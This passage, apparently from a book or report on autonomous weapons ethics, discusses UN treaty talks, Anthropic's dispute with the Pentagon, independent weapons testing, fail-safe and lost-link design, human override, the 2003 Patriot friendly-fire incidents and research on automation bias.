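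According to the UN transcript of the afternoon session, the American delegate preferred to delete the paragraph but was willing to work on the concepts. The delegate also wanted a clearer link to compliance with the law of war. Israel's delegate supported deletion because nobody had explained what standards the terms set. Türkiye's delegate objected that absolute predictability is not realistic for systems that learn, or for any complex system, including a human operator, and asked for a qualifier such as "reasonably". Pakistan's delegate replied that nobody was seeking absolute predictability. Switzerland's delegate asked how an attacker could assess collateral damage without being able to predict the weapon's effects.

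A speaker from Nottingham University proposed defining reliability as the probability that the weapon functions correctly, and predictability as the ability to anticipate its behaviour under foreseeable conditions. The Orkan was quite predictable, because anyone could foresee a scatter of about a kilometre. Recognition software may have a low average error rate and still be unpredictable, because nobody knows which vehicle it will misidentify.

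Negotiators removed the words on the final day. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text, which also lost its references to design and development and to ethical considerations. RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet, summarises a Washington Post report that the changes were made over about 15 hours in a closed session. Each of the two delegations had around ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as other countries, and small delegations couldn't keep up with the amendments. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* (2026), based on the same report, adds that a provision on human verification of targets was also removed.

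Deleting the words has little immediate legal effect. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding, and the ban on indiscriminate attacks, under which Martić was convicted, applies whatever the text contains. But that ban mostly applies when somebody attacks. Under the deleted wording, states would have been asked to find out how a weapon behaves before deploying it, when engineers can still change it.

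Israel has a point about unclear standards, since "adequately reliable" commits states to little. The better response is to define the term or set a figure. States in this same convention once did so for mines, agreeing that no more than 10 per cent could fail to self-destruct within 30 days and no more than one in a thousand could still work after 120. A mine either destroys itself or doesn't, but an error rate for target recognition means little without a description of the terrain, the traffic and the enemy's tricks. A workable rule might require states to measure and record error rates for each setting in which they plan to use a weapon, and leave the acceptable level to existing law.

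Negotiators may get another chance, because the convention's review conference ended on 21 November with a two-year mandate to develop an instrument. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the experts may also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had wanted binding negotiations to start at once, asked states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons altogether. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a deal, and the states that removed "predictable" in September can do so again.

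### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, made a sharper argument from reliability. It supplied the Pentagon on terms that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Early in 2026 Hegseth demanded that it permit any lawful use, and on 26 February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement. He argued that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and would put both American troops and civilians at risk. He did not call such weapons wrong in themselves, and thought they might prove critical for national defence. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

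Pentagon officials answered that they did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, and that the law and the department's own policies already governed the matter. They believed a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

The officials have a point about authority. Voters can remove a government but not a software company, and an army can't plan around a supplier who may withdraw in the middle of a war. However, the phrase "any lawful use" doesn't determine which uses are lawful, and the lawfulness of using a weapon that picks its own targets depends partly on its error rate. The maker of a model may know more than the buyer about where it fails. A fuze manufacturer who knew a batch was faulty would be expected to refuse to ship it, and few people would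 call that interference in military policy.

Neither side based its public case on a measured error rate for the disputed task. Amodei's claim was about the models of early 2026 and needs to be checked against each new model. Error rates already matter for weapons that people still control. RTVI, citing the Washington Post, reports that American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify almost a thousand targets in the first day of the war with Iran. If one identification in a hundred were wrong, whoever reviewed the list would have to find about ten wrong targets.

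### Who does the testing

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation could measure such rates independently. Congress created the post in 1983 so that someone outside the armed services would judge whether their weapons work in realistic conditions. Under Directive 3000.09, the director evaluates whether autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons under the office's oversight have met the testing standards, including those for performance against a resisting enemy. The director also approves test plans for the largest programmes and sets standards for the data that programmes collect once a weapon is in the field.

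In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He described much of its work as redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year. But having fewer testers doesn't reduce the number of failure-free trials needed to demonstrate a given failure rate. The services run their own tests, and a second set of evaluators can slow a programme down, but the service that wants a weapon should not decide alone that 300 trials are enough. The cut came just before the Pentagon began buying autonomous systems much faster.

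The Pentagon's new approach relies more on experience in the field. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quotes an October 2026 letter by Owen West and Max Strasiser about Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's effort to speed up autonomous warfare. They wrote that the department will use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to expand and which to cut. The letter gives no date for the start of operational testing.

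Learning from combat has a sound basis, because combat supplies the real mix of weather, traffic and enemy deception that recordings lack, and the M85 shows how far a weapon's test figures can be from its performance in war. But to show in combat that the aircraft's error rate is below one in a thousand, commanders need about 3,000 attacks without a mistake. If the true rate is one in a hundred and each mistake kills one civilian, 3,000 attacks will kill about 30 civilians. A test range can use a plywood harvester, so a mistake there kills nobody. Mistakes in combat may also go unnoticed, because an operator who sees a burning vehicle may record a destroyed tank. Unless somebody later checks the wreck, the farmer's death will count as evidence that the weapon works.

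## What a weapon should do when something fails

Better testing makes failures rarer but never rules them out, so designers also have to decide in advance what a weapon does when something fails. Many machines are designed to switch off. That works for a gun turret, but an aircraft that switches off in flight falls on whatever is below it.

### Safe for whom?

In its 2021 guide to unmanned systems, the Department of Defense defines a safe state as one in which a system poses an acceptable risk for its present task and surroundings. A fail-safe system moves to such a state when something fails. On a train, for example, air pressure holds the brakes off the wheels, so if a hose bursts, the brakes close and the train stops.

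Some systems have to keep working when a part fails. An airliner with electronic flight controls carries several computers, so that one can fail without the pilots losing control. Engineers call this fail-operational design. In graceful degradation, a system gives up some abilities and keeps others. An aircraft that loses satellite navigation might fly home using its motion sensors, with less accurate navigation and its weapons locked.

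When a fault occurs on an armed aircraft, the flight controls should keep working, because a crash could kill people below, but the missile release should lock. Designing the release to keep working no matter what fails would protect the mission but endanger anyone near the target.

According to the guide, "weapons armed" is not a safe state before deployment but is one when engaging a target, "except to the enemy". The exception is reasonable, since the tank crews are liable to attack. But an armed missile at the edge of a town also endangers the farmer and the bus passengers, whom the guide's remark leaves out. The glossary defines a safe state more strictly, as one in which the system "can perform no harm to humans, or other entities". No aircraft in flight could meet that definition, armed or not, because any aircraft can fall on someone. Engineers therefore have to use the looser definition,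 and a specification that lists a state as safe should also name the people it is safe for.

Another example in the guide is an unmanned boat whose steering cable snapped. The boat went into its preset safe state and spun until it ran out of fuel. That may be safe enough for a crew on shore, but not for a swimmer or a fishing boat close by. The guide suggests a remote shut-off switch instead.

### Rules for arming, firing and standing down

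Under the guide, a weapon should need at least two messages before it fires, one to arm it and one to fire it. Whoever controls the weapon should send each with a separate action, and the weapon should respond only if they arrive in the right order. The messages should not both originate aboard the aircraft. A stray signal or an accidental button press is then not enough to launch a missile. The rule does not prevent honest mistakes, because an operator who takes a harvester for a tank will send both messages in the right order.

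Under the guide, launching the aircraft can itself also count as authorisation to fire, if the operator has set or checked criteria such as place and time beforehand. Some weapons could not work without this provision, but it means the last human decision may come long before the shot.

No single fault should be able to release a weapon either. The guide calls for at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent a launch on its own. As with fuzes, this works only if one cause cannot defeat both. Designers can, for example, keep electrical power away from the firing circuit until the last moment, so that a short circuit cannot set off the missile. Software should store critical data in more than one area of memory and compare the copies before using them. AI should not control the firing circuits.

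An accident on 23 June 2025 at Channel Islands Harbor in California shows why a single message should not be enough to unlock a vessel's autonomous mode. A support boat was towing an unmanned Navy boat when the unmanned boat's engine started. It accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson who blamed an "inadvertent command". Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces a fuller account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Manson writes that an operator on the dock mistakenly sent a message that disabled the lock on the boat's autonomous mode. In that mode, the boat had to stay 80 metres from every other object, a rule that would normally prevent collisions but made the boat more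 dangerous here because it could not move that far away while roped to the support boat.

The captain had no way to take control of the unmanned boat and was lucky to escape serious injury. Engineers later added a physical button to block such commands. Four years earlier, the guide had recommended requiring two independent messages for any command that affects safety. If one message was enough to remove the lock, as Manson reports, this counts heavily against those responsible under the foresight test, because they had a written warning and an easy remedy.

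After a serious failure, the system should move to a preset safe state. Designers choose some of these states, and the operator can add others for each mission, such as landing at an emergency site. Losing communications for a set time should trigger the change. If that time is too short, the aircraft will abandon its mission whenever a hill briefly blocks the signal, but if it is too long, the aircraft may fly unsupervised for minutes. The software must also distinguish a lost link from planned radio silence.

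Whether a preset response is safe can depend on what other vehicles are doing. Reuters reporter David Jeans (2025) describes another Navy test, a few weeks after the harbour accident, in which one unmanned boat stalled and a second rammed it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. A person with direct knowledge told Jeans that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside software. The stall was unintended, but a boat that stopped deliberately as a safety measure would have been just as much in the way.

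*Advancing System Safety Precepts for Unmanned Systems* (Demmick, 2016), a Navy safety briefing, named "fail safe autonomy" as a critical gap in the earlier guidance. Operators routinely notice and respond to odd behaviour, so without them the machine has to do both, and to cope if its first response doesn't work. Demmick's example is the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany. An automatic warning told an airliner's crew to climb and a cargo jet's crew to descend, but a controller had told the airliner to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people. Jamming could create a similar problem for unmanned aircraft, since a whole group may lose their links at once and head for the same recovery point.

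If the link drops, a semi-autonomous weapon should choose only targets that an operator has already approved. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 contained this rule, and the guide repeats it. The aircraft may still attack the six tanks, but not a seventh that joins them later. The guide is stricter about faults in the recognition software. If the system detects such a fault, it should not attack even the approved group on its own, because it may no longer be able to tell which vehicles belong to it.

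Approvals should also expire. The guide recommends a time limit that suits the mission but gives no figure. It recommends limits for other messages too, so that an order to fire does not get stuck in a failed network and reach the weapon ten minutes late. In one of its examples, a drone has instructions to return to base if it loses its link, but it receives an order to fire just before the link fails. If contact resumes, the guide has the drone default to its "planned or expected state", without making clear whether that means firing or returning to base. An expiry time on the order would remove this ambiguity.

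An operator could calculate a limit from the last picture. Suppose there are no bystanders within D metres of the tanks, the explosion endangers anyone within r metres, and local traffic moves at up to v metres per second. The shortest time in which someone from outside could drive into danger is

t = (D − r) / v

Traffic at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres a second. If the operator can see that the area is clear for 1,000 metres around and the explosion is dangerous within 50, the approval remains valid for about 68 seconds. If the camera shows only 500 metres, it remains valid for about 32. The missile must land within that time, not just launch. The formula doesn't account for people who were hidden all along, or for tank crews surrendering, which can take less than 30 seconds. But it bases the time limit on what the operator could see, which is better than using one fixed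 limit for every mission.

### Forty seconds before release

Suppose the link drops 40 seconds before the armed aircraft is due to release its first missile, which takes another 20 seconds to reach the tank. The operator's last picture will be a minute old when the missile hits. The designers could have programmed any of five responses, which put different people at risk.

| Response | Risk to civilians | Friendly troops awaiting support | Mission |
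|---|---|---|---|
| Return to base | People under the route, if the aircraft crashes or drops a missile | Must wait for another aircraft | Attack abandoned, aircraft probably saved |
| Loiter nearby | People under the circling aircraft | Must wait until the link returns | Attack delayed, aircraft exposed to enemy fire |
| Crash in a chosen place | Anyone there, or anyone who later finds the warheads | Get no help from this aircraft | Aircraft lost, and the enemy may recover it |
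| Self-destruct | Anyone under the debris | Get no help from this aircraft | Aircraft lost, but harder for the enemy to study |
| Complete the attack | Anyone who has come near the tanks since the last picture | Get help on time | May succeed if the tanks are still there |

When an aircraft loses its control signal, whether it should return or loiter is mostly an operational matter. If both routes avoid houses, the commander is weighing fuel and the risk of losing the aircraft against the chance of attacking later. Loitering makes sense if a hill blocked the signal, because the aircraft can climb until the signal returns and the operator can reassess the situation. The choice of route is an ethical matter, because saving fuel doesn't justify taking a shorter way home that carries live missiles over a town.

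Returning to base can also wrong people. If the tanks are shelling troops who held their position because a commander promised them air support, those troops are owed more than the aircraft's safe landing. The mishap score leaves out deaths from enemy fire, so an engineer who relies on it will tend to favour return even when return leads to the most deaths.

Crashing an aircraft on purpose is sensible only if it can neither get home nor stay in the air. The guide allows for this at a site chosen beforehand. Giving up the aircraft is an operational decision, but choosing the site is an ethical one. The site also needs checking on the day, because a field that is empty at dawn may have a harvester in it by noon.

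Self-destruction usually has an operational purpose, keeping equipment out of enemy hands, but for some weapons it also protects civilians. The land-based version of the Phalanx gun fires shells that destroy themselves in the air, so that those that miss don't land on the town the gun is defending. An aircraft that blew itself up over the same town, however, would drop wreckage on it. The guide calls for self-destruction that leaves no unexploded ordnance and for a warning to the operator beforehand. The warning can't reach the operator when the link is down, so the designers have to define in advance the areas where self-destruction is disabled.

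Completing the attack is the most serious ethical choice of the five, because the missile strikes a scene that nobody is watching. If the operator's last picture showed 1,000 clear metres, the missile lands 8 seconds before the approval expires, and finishing the attack seems right if the tanks are shelling troops. If the picture showed only 500 metres, the approval expires 28 seconds before impact, and the aircraft should break off and loiter. An operator who knows that soldiers are dying may fairly accept more risk to bystanders and set a longer limit, but must do so while the link still works. The price of the missile or a wish to finish sooner does not justify a longer limit.

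A sensible default would be for the weapon to complete the attack only within the approval's time limit. Otherwise, it would move away from houses, loiter while fuel allows and then return to base. Commanders could freely adjust the loitering time, but they shouldn't be able to switch off the expiry of approvals just because it makes them miss targets.

### Aircraft that did not turn back

These plans help only if the aircraft follows them. On 13 September 2009, a crew lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, the drone stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country, so a crewed aircraft brought the drone down in a remote northern area, where it hit a mountainside. The Air Force had no reports of civilian injuries or property damage. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Reaper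 was armed and heading for Tajikistan, and that an F-15E fighter shot it down with a missile after repeated attempts to regain control failed.

Shooting down the Reaper was the right decision. It was armed, nobody controlled it, and it was about to enter a country that had no part in the war. The mountains below were also a fairly safe place for it to crash. But the safe outcome depended on having a fighter within reach and empty land underneath, and the Reaper's designers could not count on either.

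Predators, the Reaper's smaller predecessors, had similar trouble. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009) describes one that lost contact in April 2009 while carrying a Hellfire missile, did not return to base and crashed. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) describes another that lost the link sending data back to its crew the following month. It also failed to return, and nobody found the wreckage. Aviation Today's *Lost Satellite Link Caused 2017 MQ-1B Mishap, Air Force Accident Report Finds* (2019) reports that in September 2017 a crew lost control of a third Predator about 16 hours into its flight and could not restore the link. Investigators did not learn why, and the aircraft's location remained unknown.

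These cases show that designers can't assume an aircraft that loses its link will return to base. They don't show how often the return routine fails, because an aircraft that flies home as planned rarely gets an accident report. The 2021 guide's rule that crews should consider a system unsafe until they have verified its state is a good one here, because a missing Predator that was carrying a Hellfire may have crashed and left an unexploded warhead that someone could find.

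The clearest failure of a return routine came on 2 August 2010, during a test flight of an MQ-8B Fire Scout unmanned helicopter from the naval air station at Patuxent River, Maryland. The aviation news site FlightGlobal reports that operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off. The Navy had programmed the helicopter to return to base if this happened, but it flew north-west instead, into the restricted airspace around Washington. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* puts it about 40 miles from the city. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Fighters Nearly Sent to Intercept Runaway Drone That Veered Off Course*, operators needed about half an hour to regain control, which they did by switching to another ground control station.

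The Navy blamed software both for the loss of control of the Fire Scout helicopter and for its failure to follow its programmed route. If a single fault caused both, the backup was not independent of the main system. A routine for returning after a lost link is also easy to neglect, because it does nothing on a normal flight and a defect can stay hidden for years. By the rule of three, testers who want 95 per cent confidence that the routine fails no more than once in a hundred times must cut the link 300 times without a runaway. They can do much of this in a simulator and the rest over an empty range, without using up a missile. A programme office that skips these tests is therefore hard to excuse, even if nobody gets hurt, as was the case with the Fire Scout.

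### Jamming

A hill may block a link by chance, but an enemy will try to cut it when the aircraft is about to attack. Jamming can also drown out satellite navigation, and spoofing, or sending false navigation signals, can make a drone miscalculate its position. Spoofing is harder to guard against because the false signal looks normal, so it won't trigger the drone's fail-safe response unless the software compares it with data from other sensors.

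In March 2026, Ukrainian attack drones aimed at Russian ports came down in all three Baltic states within about 48 hours. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reports that one struck the chimney of a power station at Auvere in Estonia. It hurt nobody, but the head of Estonia's armed forces said it was almost certainly carrying explosives. Officials and analysts suspected Russian jamming and spoofing, though small navigation errors could also have added up on flights to targets as far as 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine.

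In May a Romanian fighter on NATO duty shot down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia, much as the F-15E had downed the Reaper. Global News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace* (2026) quotes an Estonian military statement that the aim was to limit harm to civilians. Ukraine apologised and accused Russia of steering Ukrainian drones into Estonia. By December, six drones had fallen on Estonian territory, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). Estonia's defence minister still considered both Russian interference and mistakes in setting the routes possible causes.

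These drones had fixed targets, so a human decision to attack a port did not go out of date as quickly as one to attack a moving tank. The danger was that they might explode somewhere else. Preset crash sites are of little use when a drone's software has the wrong position, and self-destruction over a town could be as bad as a crash. A better safeguard might be to keep the warhead unarmed until readings from independent sensors all place the drone near its target. If a wrong reading keeps the warhead unarmed, the attack fails, but bystanders in another country have a strong claim to that protection.

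Jamming in Ukraine has pushed designers towards short-range weapons that can finish an attack without a link to the pilot. The pilot of a small attack drone steers by its camera feed, and the signal often fails in the last few hundred metres, as the drone drops behind trees or nears a jammer. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen and software follows its image until impact. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

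Supporters regard a drone that finishes its attack after losing its link as lawfully continuing a human decision. A person chose the vehicle, and the software only carries out the attack, as the seeker in a fire-and-forget missile does. The law of armed conflict doesn't require anyone to keep control of a weapon until it lands, and nobody can recall an artillery shell. Under Directive 3000.09 such a drone is semi-autonomous because its operator picked the target, as is a Switchblade chasing a vehicle its operator picked. A rule that weapons must break off whenever the link fails would also let any army protect its tanks with a cheap jammer. And a drone that breaks off still has to come down somewhere, possibly with a live warhead.

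Critics answer that the decision to attack was based on the whole scene, which can change. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) warned that, without direct human control, a weapon might reach a target that was "no longer hostile", when a person would have noticed the change and held back. A crew may climb out with its hands up, or the bus may pull up beside the third tank. The duty to cancel an attack that has become unlawful depends on somebody noticing the change, which nobody can do without a picture of the scene. It would be perverse if an army could escape that duty by building weapons that stop sending one.

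Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different lengths of time. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds. This is comparable to a shell's flight time, and the pilot can allow for it when marking the target. But if a drone circles for twenty minutes after losing its link, the street may have filled with people since the pilot assessed it. The comparison with artillery then fails, because a gunner knows roughly when the shell will land. Directive 3000.09 partly reflects this difference by requiring weapons to complete an attack within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If they can't, they must stop or request further instructions, and without a link they can only stop.

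Both armies in Ukraine fly drones that trail a long, thin fibre-optic cable. Radio jammers cannot affect the cable, so the pilot can see through the drone's camera until impact instead of leaving it to finish the attack blind. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag or break, and it would not suit a large aircraft. But where a cable would work, a commander needs a better reason than convenience to choose a drone that attacks blind, because that choice gives up a feasible precaution.

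The software must act within the time limit and also stay on the same vehicle. Suppose the aircraft's link is dead and smoke hides the third tank for ten seconds. When the smoke clears, the software finds a large tracked vehicle nearby that roughly matches the tank. If it locks on to that vehicle, it has in effect selected a new target, which could be the harvester, even though the approval has not expired. Designers who rely on the argument from continuity should make the weapon break off the attack when it loses track of the vehicle the operator chose.

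## When human override works

If the armed aircraft loses track of the third tank and locks on to a harvester, somebody has to stop it. The operator can do so with a screen and a button while the radio link holds. Whether this saves the farmer depends on what the button does and whether the operator sees a reason to press it in time.

### Approval, veto, abort and takeover

Human override is an operator's power to stop, change or take over what a system is doing. It takes several forms. With approval, the software proposes a target and the system attacks only if the operator agrees. With a veto, the software shows the operator a target and the system attacks unless the operator objects. An abort ends an attack or mission that has already begun. In a takeover, the operator flies the aircraft or steers the missile by hand.

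Approval and veto can look almost the same on a screen, but if the operator does nothing, an attack that needs approval lapses, while one that is subject to a veto goes ahead. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 attacks, 10 of them on the wrong vehicle, and the operator is too busy to look at one proposal in five. Under approval, about 198 proper attacks lapse, though the crew can try many of them again. Under a veto, those attacks go ahead, but so do about two on the wrong vehicle. In both cases, jamming has the same effect as an operator who is too busy to respond.

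An operator can usually abort an aircraft's attack before it fires, but can abort a missile in flight only if the designers gave it a receiver and somewhere harmless to go. Takeover is the hardest override for the operator, who must know what the software was doing and have a link fast enough to steer by. If the video arrives two seconds late, flying by hand close to the ground may be more dangerous than leaving the software in control.

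### The American wording

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defence bill, quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads the phrase as requiring broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control. On this reading, a commander who studies a district and then sends in a weapon that picks its own targets there could meet the standard, even if nobody can stop the weapon afterwards.

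The directive is more exact about operator-supervised weapons, which operators must be able to stop before the damage becomes unacceptable. For both these and semi-autonomous weapons, it requires controls that trained operators can readily understand. The display must show the system's status and distinguish the operator's actions from the software's.

The Department of Defense guide of 2021 deals with each kind of override separately. Under the guide, a weapon should fire only with the consent of a human or of a "control entity" applying criteria that the operator has set or checked. A control entity can be a human or software, so one program may consent to a shot that another program proposes. A simple program that blocks every shot outside a boundary may be more dependable than a tired person, but it can check only the criteria it has. If nobody wrote a rule about buses, for example, it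 will consent to a shot even when a bus is in view.

Under the guide, the operator should also be able to take control "as appropriate and feasible" and to abort the mission "if appropriate and feasible". Some qualifier is necessary, since nobody can take over a missile one second before impact. But feasibility depends largely on the design. A contractor who leaves out the receiver makes an abort infeasible and could then cite the qualifier as an excuse. The guide's rules for engineers, however, call for an abort function that moves the system to a safe state, without that qualifier. The sensible reading of the two together is that the function has to exist, and the qualifier covers only moments when using it would be impossible or dangerous.

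### What the operator needs

To override the system, an operator needs information, time, understanding, authority and a working command path. When the bus pulls up beside the third tank, the camera has to show it while there is still time to act. The operator has to know that the software won't hold fire by itself, and has to be allowed to stop the attack without first telephoning a superior. The command then has to reach the aircraft.

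The override fails if any one of these five conditions is missing. The captain of the Vincennes had the authority and the firing key, but his main screens did not show the aircraft's live altitude. At Sangin, the analysts' doubts never reached anyone who could stop the strike. If each condition is present in nine emergencies out of ten, and they fail independently, all five are present in only about 59 per cent of emergencies (0.9⁵).

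Small delays also add up. Say the bus comes into view 12 seconds before the missile is due to launch. The video takes 2 seconds to arrive, the operator takes 4 to notice the bus and 3 to decide, and the command takes 2 to get back. The attack stops with one second to spare. If the operator notices the bus three seconds later because they were watching a second aircraft, the command arrives two seconds after launch.

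### A time budget for missile defence

Air-defence crews have less time, because their targets are flying at them. If a radar first sees a missile at range R and the missile flies at speed v, the time left for an interceptor is

t = R/v − (detection + display + decision + command)

Suppose a ship's radar detects a low-flying missile 28 kilometres away. At 700 metres a second, the missile will arrive in 40 seconds. The software takes 6 seconds to confirm the track and 2 to display it, the operator takes 15 to decide, and the launcher takes 3 to respond, which leaves 14 seconds. If the interceptor needs 8 to meet the missile at a safe distance, the crew has 6 seconds to spare.

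Now suppose n missiles arrive together and one operator must approve each shot in turn. Detection, display and the interceptor's flight take 16 of the 40 seconds, which leaves the operator 24 seconds to divide among the missiles. Each launch command takes 3 seconds, so the operator has 24/n − 3 seconds to decide on each missile.

| Missiles arriving together | Seconds for each decision |
|---|---|
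| 1 | 21 |
| 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 |

More operators would help. An operator could also approve all eight shots at once, but without examining each track. Most navies deal with the problem by having a human decide earlier. The captain decides when to switch on the automatic mode, which direction it covers and how fast an object must fly to count as a threat.

This arithmetic is a good argument for automatic defence against missiles, but not for automatic attacks on tanks. Six tanks at the edge of a town will not hit the operator in 40 seconds. They may be shelling friendly troops, so delay can lead to deaths, but the operator usually has time to look at the picture again. A programme office that wants to replace approval with a veto on an attack weapon should have to show how much time that weapon's operator has, rather than rely on figures from missile defence.

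### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system with a radar, a control van and several launchers. Its crew can approve each launch, or switch to an automatic mode in which the system fires unless somebody stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

In the early hours of 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) that the Patriot's software had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The classification rules were very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than only those Iraq was likely to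 have. The rules of engagement then let the Patriot crew fire in self-defence.

Electronic identification should have saved the Tornado, but the battery's challenge got no answer, probably because the aircraft's transponder had lost power. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler identification mode. Its own communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through another battery and lacked wider information about who was flying where.

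The Patriot crew, not the software, made the decision to fire on the Tornado, and they had about a minute to make it. The board found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their exercises had covered generic threats more than false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They could have refused to fire, but they had almost no grounds for refusing and believed the supposed missile was coming for them.

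A day later, an American F-16's instruments warned its pilot of a hostile radar. The pilot fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery, and damaged it. Nobody was hurt.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy in his F/A-18 over central Iraq. Central Command's investigation found that Patriot operators had mistaken his aircraft for an Iraqi ballistic missile. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes the sequence. After the Tornado's loss, crews kept their launchers on standby as a precaution but left the control software in automatic mode. When the missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, meaning only to prepare. The software already had a target and permission to fire, and the standby setting had been the real safeguard, so the order caused an immediate launch.

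The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas and had probably destroyed them all. The board blamed the friendly-fire deaths on poor electronic identification, a poorly shared air picture, and an operating method designed for heavy missile attacks, in which the system ran largely automatically and crews trusted the software. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in Iraq, more than 4,500 for every ballistic missile, so even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill somebody. The board called for more operator involvement and control.

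John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since its early years. In *The Human Side of Automation* (2005), he and his colleagues reported that operational tests had revealed misclassified tracks well before the war. Later software did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it. The Army had also automated the operators' old tasks without working out what their new job required. It drilled them in set routines, although a supervisor of automation mostly needs the expertise to recognise when the routine is wrong.

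In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley argued that people are bad at watching an automatic system for hours and then stepping in within seconds, and that a poorly trained crew makes such a system fully automatic in practice. That describes well how Patriot was supervised in 2003. The test results also make these deaths ethical failures under the foresight test, and responsibility for them extends well beyond the crews in the control vans.

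### Automation bias

The Patriot crews may have shown automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It leads people to miss problems because the machine gave no warning, or to follow bad advice despite contrary evidence.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had eighty students fly a simulated aircraft, some with a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions and some without. All the students had gauges that were always right, and the researchers told them so. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

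Greater reliability can make supervision worse. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers steered and managed fuel in a flight simulator while an automatic system monitored the engines. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between good and poor. A programme office that improves its target-recognition software therefore can't assume that operators will still catch the same share of the remaining mistakes.

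In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn tested the effect in a military setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among the best informed. The difficulty of the task and the researchers' description of the adviser's competence also mattered. If soldiers behave similarly, a short familiarisation course could leave them with the level of knowledge at which people trust AI most.

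Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied simulated decisions to kill in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants judged from brief images whether targets were enemies or civilians, then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent.

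These volunteers were not wartime air-defence operators, and their mistakes would not have killed anyone. Professionals may check more carefully, but they also face more fatigue and pressure. The Patriot inquiries suggest that training can strengthen the bias as easily as weaken it.

The numbers matter most when people review targets in bulk. If a list of 1,000 targets contains ten mistakes, and reviewers accept bad advice as often as Skitka's students did, six or seven mistakes will get through. One reviewer working for 24 hours straight would have 86 seconds per target. Ten reviewers splitting the list would have more than 14 minutes per target. The value of the review therefore depends partly on how many people the commander assigns to it.

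### Meaningful human control

Many campaigners and governments want a stronger standard than "appropriate" judgment. Article 36, a British campaign group, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" from 2013. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase its best-known definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), drawing on theories of what makes people responsible for their actions.

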